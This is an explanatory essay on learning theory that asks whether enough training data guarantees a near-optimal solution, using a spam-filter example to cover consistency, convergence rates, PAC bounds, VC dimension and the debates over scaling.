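# Does enough data guarantee a good solution? What is known about how much data learning systems need

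## The belief in data and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer system gets better at a task by processing examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of its successes since about 2012 have come from neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent sets the parameters. It measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, works out which small adjustment would reduce the error fastest, makes that adjustment, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. For networks with several layers, there is no general proof that this process ends at the best available setting of the parameters. Gradient descent on a neural network is therefore a *learning heuristic*, a procedure that improves a system from examples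 and often works but has not been proven to find the best solution.

Many people in AI expect such a procedure to come close to the best possible solution if it gets enough data. This expectation combines several claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others. Separating them requires a few definitions.

### A spam filter as the running example

Suppose an email provider wants a filter that separates spam from legitimate mail. Users have already marked some messages, and each message with its mark is one training example. The examples come from a *distribution*, which describes how likely each combination of message and mark is. Most theorems about learning assume that the training examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when spammers change tactics, because the new messages then come from a different distribution.

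Some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose one message in ten is a commercial newsletter that 90% of recipients regard as spam and 10% want, and nothing in the message shows which group a recipient belongs to. The best possible filter marks every copy as spam and is wrong about 10% of them, or 1% of all mail. Even if it sorts everything else perfectly, its error is 1%, and no amount of data will lower that. A *good solution* is a learned system whose error on new cases is close to this minimum. In this example, that would include a filter with 1.2% error but not one with 5%.

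Gradient descent cannot work directly with a count of mistakes, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the count unchanged. So the filter outputs a probability, and training reduces a *loss*, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter assigned to the correct mark. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when the filter is confidently wrong and assigns the correct mark only 0.01. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

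The loss also has a *floor*, the amount that would remain with unlimited data and model size because the data are partly unpredictable. In the newsletter example the floor is about 0.03 per message, and a filter's loss above that is its *reducible loss*. A *learning curve* plots error on new cases against the number of training examples. The provider's curve might fall from 12% at a thousand messages to 6% at ten thousand and 4% at a hundred thousand.

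### Three claims of different strength

With these terms, the belief in data comes apart into three claims:

- **Improvement:** more data usually lowers the error on new cases.
- **Convergence:** as the data grow without limit, the error approaches the lowest achievable.
- **Sufficiency:** an amount of data that someone could really collect and process brings the error close to the lowest achievable.

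Improvement does not imply convergence. The provider's curve could keep falling from 4% without ever getting below 2.5%, even though the best possible filter achieves 1%. Convergence does not imply sufficiency either, because it can be too slow. Suppose the gap above the minimum shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of examples. Cutting the gap to a tenth then takes ten billion times as many examples. A provider that starts with a million messages would need 10^16, which is over a million for every person alive.

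Many arguments about data show that more of it improves results, then conclude that enough of it will produce a good solution. The second claim is stronger, and theorists have terms for claims of that kind. A learner has *universal consistency* if, for every distribution, its error converges to the lowest achievable as the number of examples grows. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of examples sufficient, or necessary, to reach a given error with a given probability.

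### Where the remaining error comes from

A filter can fall short of the best possible one for up to three reasons. Suppose the filter is a small neural network that registers which words a message contains but ignores their order. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of all solutions it could output, and none of them can distinguish two messages that contain the same words in a different order. The class may therefore lack a good solution. If it contains one, the sample may be too small to identify it, because other members of the class fit the same hundred thousand messages just as well. Even if the examples do identify it, training may fail to find it.

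Write *R*(*f*) for the error of filter *f* on new mail, *R*\* for the lowest achievable error and *R*_H for the lowest error within the hypothesis class. Let *f*_fit be the member of the class that best fits the training examples, and *f*_out the filter that training actually delivers. Then

*R*(*f*_out) − *R*\* = [*R*_H − *R*\*] + [*R*(*f*_fit) − *R*_H] + [*R*(*f*_out) − *R*(*f*_fit)].

The equation holds because the intermediate terms cancel, and it is useful because it shows how much each source adds to the gap. Suppose the error is 1% for the best possible filter, 2.5% for the best in the class, 3.5% for the best fit to the sample and 4% for the delivered filter. The gap of 3 percentage points then divides into 1.5 from the class, 1 from the sample and 0.5 from training. Statisticians call these approximation, estimation and optimisation error.

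More data directly reduces only the estimation error. With this network, the provider's error would still be 2.5% or higher even after training on a billion messages. A larger network reduces the approximation error but usually needs more examples, because it has many more candidate filters to choose among. This is one reason developers enlarge models and data sets together. The optimisation term can be negative, because stopping the training early sometimes yields a filter that does better on new mail than the one that fits the old mail best.

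### How the belief grew

An early and much-cited experiment comes from natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) observed that researchers still developed and compared their methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online. The test task was to choose the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as *then* and *than*. Correct examples were easy to get, because any well-edited text contains them.

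Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, describes how the two researchers trained five learners on a corpus of up to a billion words. Accuracy kept rising, even though the learning curve of the best method then known had nearly flattened by a million words. The rise was roughly linear in the logarithm of the corpus size, so each tenfold increase in text produced a similar gain. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million. The ranking of the learners also changed with corpus size. A trivial method that mostly counted which word had appeared between the same two neighbours was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

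This is strong evidence of improvement, but it cannot be evidence of convergence, because a curve that is still climbing doesn't show where it will stop. Banko and Brill investigated this limit by sorting a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the informative word had never occurred in training, so more text might help. In 42%, the features that the learner used could not determine the right answer, so more text would not help. In the terms above, that is mostly approximation error. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the test text itself.

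They also estimated the cost of a billion words for a task where people must check the labels. At 5.5 seconds per word and $10 an hour, it would be $15 million. They called this infeasible but thought better tools might cut the cost to a small fraction of that.

Curran and Osborne replied the following year in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002). They estimated how frequent each word is, which looks far easier than choosing between confusable words. With a billion words of text, many of the estimates stabilized, but some did not. One plausible reason is that text is not a series of independent draws from a fixed distribution. A rare name can appear many times in one document and be absent from the next ten thousand.

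In 2009, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They also wrote that in many cases there seems to be "a threshold of sufficient data", and that for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering every distinction that people care about. Their illustration was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which worked poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. They supported the billion figure with only a handful of cases. They attributed the success of speech recognition and translation to the examples that already exist because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes. For tasks that nobody performs routinely, someone has to make the examples.

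*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is about computation, though people often cite it for the same belief. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He mentions huge training sets only once. Data is hardly a problem in Go, because a program can use computation to generate new examples by playing against itself. Sutton also claims only that general methods beat their rivals in the long run, and a method can do that while its error is still far above the lowest achievable.

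*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) set out the boldest version a year later, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's results continued the *scaling laws* that the company had fitted to smaller models (formulas that give loss as a function of data, model size or computation). The essay's strong hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. A weaker hypothesis, which the essay attributes to Google's DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then scale.

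Gwern suggested why more data might change the kind of solution a network finds. Networks pick up shortcuts first, because shortcuts are quick to learn. On a small data set, a network can predict sums well enough from a memorised table. Internet text contains too many different sums for a table of reasonable size, so at some point the most compact way to predict them all is a procedure for adding.

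The essay also lists reasons for doubt. The method might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, or models might keep learning surface facts without ever learning the underlying reasoning. Gwern took GPT-3 as a sign that these fears were misplaced, but wrote "I don't know" about which abilities a further drop in loss would bring.

### How many researchers hold it

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in May and June 2022 for their own opinions and for a guess at their colleagues' answers. One statement, close to the sufficiency claim, was that with all the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had predicted on average that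 47% would, the largest misjudgement in the survey. Over 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, compared with an average prediction of 58%.

The answer format could explain part of the misjudgement. Respondents guessed in bands of twenty percentage points, and an unsure person tends to pick the middle band. But this would not explain why they underestimated support for the opposing views. About half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require built-in assumptions designed by experts, but the predictions for both were well below half. Researchers did overestimate how many of their colleagues believed in scale.

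The 327 respondents whose answers counted were about 5% of the active authors in the field. Of these respondents, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States, where 35% of the members of the field's main professional association were based. The statement is also extreme, because it covers "any important" problem and allows only existing techniques, so a researcher could reject it and still accept both improvement and convergence.

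A later survey asked about a more distant goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that learns at least as effectively as people do. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), gathered 475 responses for a panel report on the future of AI research, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the 475 thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The actual question was broader, covering current AI approaches in general. The 76% may well also come from a self-selected part of the 475, because respondents chose their topics: slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI.

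General intelligence is also a different target from a good solution as defined above. A language model could come very close to its loss floor without being generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent system could still have plenty of reducible loss. Both surveys are also old for this field. The first closed months before the release of ChatGPT, and the second appeared in March 2025. But they do show that, among the mostly academic researchers surveyed, the strong form of the belief was much less common than its reputation suggested.

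### The present dispute

Since then the improvement claim has continued to hold. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and points to models that now carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. It also reports doubts from people with inside knowledge of the method. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work in 2012 helped start the era of large neural networks, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

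LeCun objects to the kind of model being trained and to its training objective. A language model predicts raw data word by word. He wants systems that predict a compressed description of a scene and discard irrelevant detail, combined with systems that act and learn from the consequences. If he is right, the shortfall comes from the hypothesis class and the choice of loss, and more text of the same kind would not remove it.

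Other sceptics point to *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida had to log with the more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones, behind the driving system of Waymo, the robotaxi company. The comparison somewhat understates the human's practice, since a teenager has already spent years seeing and moving. It is a weak objection to convergence, because Waymo's cars do drive, but it does count against sufficiency, especially in tasks where nobody can send out a fleet or build a simulator to produce the missing examples.

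## What unlimited data guarantees

Convergence describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so mathematicians can study it without asking how much data anyone could collect. They have proved that several learners converge. The statistician Charles Stone gave the first proof that covers every distribution, and the learner he studied was one of the simplest in use.

### Nearest neighbours

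Suppose the email provider describes each message by a list of *d* numbers, such as how often each of *d* words occurs in it. The *k-nearest-neighbour rule* stores all the marked messages. When a new message arrives, the rule finds the *k* stored messages whose numbers are closest to its own and takes a majority vote of their marks.

One neighbour is too few, however much mail is stored, because the rule copies one person's opinion. With enough mail, the message nearest to a copy of the newsletter that 90% of recipients regard as spam is another copy, marked by one random recipient. That person and the new recipient disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, so the rule misclassifies about 18% of copies, while the best possible filter misclassifies about 10%. A vote of the three nearest messages lowers the error to 12%, and a vote of 101 lowers it almost to 10%. But if only 55% of recipients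 regard a message as spam, a vote of 101 disagrees with the majority of recipients about one time in six. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi explain in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* that for any fixed number of neighbours *k*, the error converges, as the data grows, to a number between the lowest achievable and twice that.

So *k* has to grow with the number of examples *n*, but more slowly than *n*. If a tenth of all stored mail always voted, most of the voters would have little in common with the new message, however much mail there was. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that if *k* grows without limit while *k*/*n* shrinks to zero, the expected error converges to the lowest achievable for every distribution. Setting *k* to the square root of *n* meets both conditions. A million stored messages would then supply 1,000 voters, and a trillion would supply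 a million, a much smaller share.

Let η(*x*) be the share of all recipients of message *x* who regard it as spam, and η_n(*x*) the share among its *k* nearest neighbours. The best filter marks *x* as spam when η(*x*) is above one half, and the nearest-neighbour rule does so when η_n(*x*) is. If their verdicts differ, one half lies between the two shares, and the rule's verdict adds |2η(*x*) − 1| to the error, which is at most 2|η(*x*) − η_n(*x*)|. The rule's error therefore approaches that of the best filter if η_n gets close to η on average.

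The average of the neighbours' marks can differ from the share for *x* for two reasons. First, the marks are only a sample of opinion. The variance of an average of *k* independent marks is at most 1/(4*k*), so this error goes to zero as *k* grows. Second, the neighbours are different messages, with different shares. But *k*/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows, so even the farthest of the *k* neighbours gets closer and closer to *x*. If η is continuous, the neighbours' shares then approach that of *x*.

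The hard part is that η may not be continuous. Stone's proof replaces it with a continuous function that differs from it by less than ε on average, which is possible for any positive ε. The few messages on which the two functions differ a lot could still cause trouble if they were neighbours disproportionately often, but a geometric limit prevents this. In a plane, six wedges of 60 degrees cover the area around any point. Of two points in the same wedge, the farther one is closer to the other than to the centre, so the centre can be the nearest neighbour of at most six points (ties aside). A similar limit holds in *d* dimensions and depends only on *d* and *k*. The influence of the exceptional messages is therefore at most a fixed multiple of ε, and ε can be as small as one likes.

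This step needs a finite number of dimensions, or something close to it. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) extends the theorem to more general spaces that satisfy a similar condition. *Applying Supervised Learning Algorithms and a New Feature Selection Method* (2014) mentions an example by Cérou and Guyader in which the theorem fails in infinitely many dimensions, even for a bell-shaped distribution.

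The guarantee covers every distribution, including some that look unlearnable. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi describe one in which half the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the other half are fractions from a fixed list, each half as likely as the one before. The task is to tell whether an input is a fraction. Copying the label of the single nearest neighbour succeeds, even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to every point. A sample of a million examples contains about 500,000 random points but only about 20 different fractions, because the common ones keep recurring. A new fraction almost always matches a stored one exactly, and a new random point has one of those 20 fractions as its nearest neighbour only about once in 25,000 cases.

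### A network trained by gradient descent

The nearest-neighbour rule can produce more and more complicated filters as mail accumulates, so its approximation error shrinks to zero. A network of fixed size, such as the provider's word-counting one, cannot do this. A network has to grow with the data to be universally consistent.

Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, proved that a growing network trained by gradient descent is universally consistent. The network predicts a number *y* from *d* inputs, and its error is the expected squared difference between its prediction and the true average of *y* for those inputs. As the amount of data grows, this error converges to zero for every distribution in which *y*² has a finite average. The result also applies to classification, because a spam filter can predict the share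 of recipients who would call a message spam and label the message spam if that share exceeds one half.

The network consists of *K* subnetworks side by side, each with several layers of *r* neurons, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem has these main conditions:

- The weights in the final sum start at zero. All the inner weights start at random values, within ranges that widen slowly as *n* grows.
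- The steps are tiny, smaller than *K*^(−3/2), and their number is only slightly larger than 1 divided by the step size. The inner weights therefore barely move.
- *r* is at least 2*d*, and *K* grows faster than *n*^*r*, though no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- The training objective includes a penalty on large final weights, a device known as regularization.

With 10 inputs, *r* is at least 20, so for 1,000 examples *n*^*r* is at least 10^60. A condition on growth doesn't fix *K* at any one sample size, but a network that followed the formula here would have more than 10^60 subnetworks and take more than 10^90 steps. For comparison, GPT-3 has about 10^11 parameters. Each doubling of the data would multiply the number of subnetworks by at least a million.

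The proof needs this size because it relies on chance to provide good inner weights. Among so many random subnetworks, some will already compute useful features of the input, so gradient descent only has to find good final weights. Because the inner weights stay almost still, the loss as a function of the final weights is a single bowl, and small steps lead towards the bottom. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, go further, noting as a by-product of such proofs that learning the inner weights "is not important", and one of the constructions they cite does not train the inner weights at all.

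The theorem shows that gradient descent can be universally consistent, which removes one objection to the belief that enough data guarantees a good solution. It does not explain why practical networks succeed, because they are vastly smaller than the networks in the theorem and, unlike those, change their inner weights during training. On some tasks, gradient descent fails with networks of any feasible size.

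When training stops also matters. Drews and Kohler cite an earlier proof that a learner cannot be universally consistent in their setting if it reproduces its training data exactly. The single nearest neighbour has the same weakness, since it repeats every mark in the store, including the untypical ones from the 10% of people who wanted the newsletter.

Drews and Kohler's later paper, *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023), removes the penalty on large weights. But its theorem covers only inputs within a bounded range and requires *K* to grow faster than *n*^(*r*+2), which raises the figure in the illustration to 10^66. The proof also relies on guessing.

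### Why no rate follows

A universally consistent learner will eventually get within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest achievable error, but nobody can say in advance how many examples that will take, and no better proof could change this. Devroye and colleagues consider any sequence of numbers that starts no higher than 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly. They prove that for every learner there is a distribution on which its expected error after *n* examples is at least the *n*th number, for every *n*, even though a perfect solution exists. One such sequence starts at 6.25%, is still above 0.6% after a billion examples and does not get below 0.1% until after 10^61.

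The construction resembles a catalogue with infinitely many serial numbers, each labelled yes or no by a coin toss. After *n* examples, a learner knows the labels of at most *n* serial numbers and can only guess the rest. If the rare numbers together make up a large enough part of all draws, the error falls as slowly as the chosen sequence. The nearest-neighbour rule still converges on this catalogue, but only as fast as new numbers appear in the data.

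Thomas Cover had proved a weaker version in 1968, for sequences that fall like a small power of *n*. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) extended it to all sequences, but only for infinitely many values of *n*, not every *n*. Results of this kind use one fixed distribution for all *n*, whereas in worst-case bounds for finite samples the bad distribution may change with *n* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995).

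This may be less worrying for the email provider because the bad distribution is tailored to one learner, and another learner might do well on it. A catalogue of coin tosses also has no pattern to learn. Still, real data contain something like its rare entries. In most of the errors that Banko and Brill examined after training on a billion words, the informative word had never occurred in the training data.

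Faster convergence requires assumptions about the task. Drews and Kohler assume that the average of *y* is Hölder smooth, which limits how much it can change when the inputs change slightly. They then prove that the squared error of their 2023 network falls at a rate close to *n*^(−1/(1+*d*)). At that rate, with 10 inputs (*d* = 10), halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 billion times as much. For the roughest functions they allow, this is nearly the best possible worst-case rate, so most of the slowness comes from the task and not from gradient descent.

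More structure helps a great deal. If the true function is a sum of terms that each depend on only two of the inputs, the rate improves to about *n*^(−1/3), and cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data. Kohler and colleagues obtain a similar gain when the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of inputs. Images are the usual example, because only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements form a recognizable picture.

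But the provider cannot confirm such an assumption from the data. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi point out that no sample can show whether η is twice differentiable. Even knowing that η is smooth would not guarantee a rate without a limit on how finely it can wiggle. The slow-rate theorem holds even for infinitely differentiable functions, because they can wiggle as finely as one likes.

### Three possible rates

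*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise result for cases where some member of a given hypothesis class makes no mistakes, or practically none. It proves that, apart from trivial classes, the best guaranteed rate at which a learner's error falls with the number of examples, *n*, is either exponential, proportional to 1/*n*, or arbitrarily slow, so no class has a best rate of, say, 1/√*n*.

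A finite class gives the exponential rate. Suppose it contains 1,000 filters, one perfect and each of the others wrong on at least 1% of mail. A flawed filter classifies *n* examples correctly with probability at most 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one flawed filter makes no mistakes on them is at most 1,000 × 0.99^*n*. This bound is about 4% after 1,000 examples and two in a million after 2,000.

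When the task is to learn a threshold on a line, the error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. For instance, a filter might mark a message as spam when some score, such as the share of capital letters, reaches a certain value. A learner can tell only from the examples that this value lies between the scores of the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam. If the scores are spread evenly, the gap between those two scores is about 2/*n* wide, so ten times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth.

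For the class of all functions, as in the catalogue example, the rate can be arbitrarily slow. Strictly, this is the class of all measurable functions, which excludes only some that have no practical use.

A guessing game determines which rate applies. An opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent may declare the prediction wrong as long as some member of the class fits all the answers so far. If the learner can guarantee that it will make only finitely many mistakes, the rate is exponential. With thresholds on a continuous line, the opponent can force mistakes forever by always naming another point inside the remaining gap. The mistakes must eventually stop if the threshold is a whole number, because the learner can predict "legitimate" until the opponent first answers "spam", say at a score of 50, after which at most 50 thresholds remain. In a harder version,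 the opponent names larger and larger batches of inputs. If the opponent can continue forever with every combination of labels in each batch still possible, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022), in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework*, found the same three rates for tasks with more than two labels. Noise changes the picture somewhat. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped the requirement that the class contain a near-perfect solution and measured the error above the best in the class. They found four rates:

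| Hypothesis class | Best rate without noise | Best rate with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
| Whole-number thresholds | exponential | as close to exponential as one likes, but short of it |
| Thresholds on a continuous line | 1/*n* | faster than 1/√*n*, possibly by a very thin margin |
| All functions | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Even with an exponential rate, the provider can't work out how much mail to collect, because the guarantee has the form *C* × e^(−*cn*), where *C* and *c* depend on the unknown distribution. If *c* is one trillionth, it takes a trillion examples to cut the error to about a third. Every network on a digital computer belongs to a finite class, because its parameters have finite precision. But for a network as large as GPT-3, with 16 bits per parameter, the bound from the 1,000-filter example stays above 100% until about 2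 × 10^14 examples.

The learners that achieve these rates are also special ones, which the researchers built from winning strategies for the game. Gradient descent instead tries to fit the training examples. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied learners that may output any member of the class that makes no mistakes on the training data. An exponential rate is possible for whole-number thresholds, but the worst such learner achieves only 1/*n*. For some other classes where an exponential rate is possible, the worst such learner is arbitrarily slow.

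A learner that chooses a filter with the best fit to its training data may never improve, even with unlimited data. Suppose it can choose a spam filter that marks everything as spam, or any filter that marks only a finite list of messages. If all mail is spam and no message ever repeats, the learner can choose the filter that marks only the messages it has seen, which fits the training data perfectly and is wrong about every new message. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that with noisy labels, the excess error of best-fit learners, measured against the best error possible in the class, can shrink exponentially, faster than 1/√*n*, or arbitrarily slowly as the number of examples *n* grows. These results concern the worst choice among solutions that fit equally well, and gradient descent may choose better.

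### When the source changes

Most of the theorems on consistency assume that training examples and future cases share a single distribution and that the examples are independent. Examples from text are not independent, as Curran and Osborne's word counts suggested. Kohler and colleagues show that independence can be relaxed, with rates that hold if the dependence between two examples fades exponentially with the number of examples between them. But they still require every example, including the future case, to have the same distribution.

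The reason is that the error that converges to zero is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in training. If the marks keep their meaning and only the frequencies change, with no kind of message becoming more than *B* times as common, the excess error grows to at most *B* times its earlier value. It still converges to zero, but the provider may need a much smaller error before the change. If a type of fraud makes up one message in 10,000 in training and later one in ten, a filter that misses all of it loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy at first and 10 points later.

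Kinds of message that never occurred in training have no weight in the average, so the theorems guarantee nothing about how the filter handles them. If such messages make up 5% of new mail and the filter does no better than chance on them, they add 2.5 percentage points to its error, and no amount of old mail is guaranteed to reduce that.

The problem is worse when the right answers change. Suppose the newsletter improves, so that 90% of recipients now want it. A filter that has converged on the old answer misclassifies 90% of new copies. The nearest-neighbour rule can correct itself only when the store holds about as many new copies as old ones. A provider with a thousand old copies therefore needs roughly a thousand new ones, but one with a million needs roughly a million, so the larger store delays a good solution.

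## How many examples the theory of finite samples asks for

Universal consistency gives the email provider no figure for how much mail to collect, because no single amount is enough for every distribution. Theorists can give a figure if the provider accepts a weaker guarantee in two ways. First, the filter only has to come close to the best member of a fixed hypothesis class, which may be much worse than the best possible filter. Second, the guarantee may occasionally fail, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

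### Probably approximately correct

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a framework of this kind in 1984. Its modern form uses a margin of error ε and a failure probability δ. A provider might choose a margin of 1 percentage point and a 1% chance of failure. A learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) for a hypothesis class if, for every ε and δ, there is a number of examples *n* that is enough, under any distribution, to bring the learner's error within ε of the lowest error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such *n* is the sample complexity.

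Suppose the class *H* is finite and contains a perfect filter, and the learner outputs any filter that makes no mistakes on the examples. The earlier argument about 1,000 filters works for any class size |*H*| and any margin ε. The probability that some filter with an error above ε gets all *n* examples right by luck is below |*H*| × (1 − ε)^*n*, and therefore below |*H*| × e^(−ε*n*). This is at most δ if

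*n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 filters and the provider's choices, *n* is about 1,150. For a million filters it rises only to about 1,840, because *n* grows with the logarithm of the number of filters.

If no filter is perfect, the learner has to compare measured error rates, which all differ slightly from the true ones. For a single filter, the difference exceeds ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−*n*ε²/2). If it exceeds ε/2 for none of the filters, the filter with the lowest measured error has a true error within ε of the best filter's. The same counting argument gives *n* ≥ 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ)/ε², which is about 244,000 examples for the 1,000 filters, over 200 times as many as before. Theorists use the term *uniform convergence* when the measured errors of all members of a class approach their true errors together.

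The logarithm of the class size is in effect a count of bits. A small network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings. For this network, the two formulas require 11 million examples if one setting is perfect and 2.2 billion if none is.

### VC dimension

If the parameters can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the formulas give no answer. But on a given set of *n* messages, two filters differ only if they mark some message differently, so we can count distinct patterns of marks instead of filters. A class *shatters* a set of messages if it can produce all 2^*n* patterns on it. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

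Filters that mark a message as spam when its score exceeds a threshold have VC dimension 1. They can mark a single message either way, but they can't mark the lower-scoring of two messages as spam without also marking the other. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. They can separate the corners of a triangle in every way, but no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. Any other four points also have at least one split that no line can make.

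Once *n* exceeds the VC dimension *D*, the number of patterns grows only about as fast as *n*^*D*. With *D* = 3, a class can produce at most 167 million patterns on 1,000 messages, of the roughly 10^301 possible. This slow growth is why a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. If the class contains a perfect filter, the best achievable worst-case error is about *D*/*n*, so the provider needs about *D*/ε examples. If it doesn't, the provider needs about *D*/ε². No learner can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from constant factors, although the error may fall much faster for one fixed distribution.

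If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the VC dimension can be infinite even with a single parameter. The curves sin(α*x*), one for each value of α, can wiggle finely enough to separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Counting parameters therefore can't replace working out the VC dimension. When the VC dimension is small, as it is for many search algorithms with a few adjustable settings, the bounds give usable numbers.

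### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* rule out a learner that does well on everything, so the provider can't avoid choosing a class. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Someone who has tasted six kinds must predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possibilities. Any prediction is entirely right in one of them, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so every method has an error of one half when averaged over all the possibilities.

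A textbook version concerns learners that have seen at most half of the possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though another learner makes no mistakes on it. The reasoning is the same as in the catalogue of coin tosses. If all inputs are equally likely and their labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error over all labellings is at least 1/4, and some labelling must give an expected error at least that high. With 100 words that are each present or absent, there are about 10^30 possible messages, so no provider will ever see half of them.

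David Wolpert, who developed the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world where past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert's answer was that users of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to assume equal weighting in the first place.

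They accept the weaker conclusion that any rule that turns data alone into predictions will fail on some task that another rule can learn. But many standard methods also take a hypothesis class as input, and their guarantees are relative to that class. Choosing the filter with the fewest mistakes on the examples is then provably better than choosing the one with the most. The theorems also don't contradict Stone's result, because the nearest-neighbour rule eventually learns each of these bad tasks, although there is a worse one for every *n*.

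Whether the theorems matter in practice depends on which tasks occur. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. Almost all conceivable labellings are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the list of labels could produce them, but such labellings are rare in practice. This is an empirical reason for optimism about neural networks, but it doesn't establish how many examples they need.

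### A network with 70 billion parameters

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves bounds for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. For networks with *W* parameters and *L* layers, the largest possible VC dimension is between *c* × *WL* log(*W*/*L*) and *C* × *WL* log *W*, where *c* and *C* are constants.

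If the constants are set to 1, a network with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers has a VC dimension of the order of 10^14, because *WL* is 5.6 × 10^12 and the logarithm is between 20 and 36, depending on its base. An error of 1% would then take about 10^16 examples. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a ReLU network that gives yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and has components other than ReLUs. The constants also matter, since the explicit construction behind the lower bound gives a VC dimension of only about 10^13 for a network of this size.

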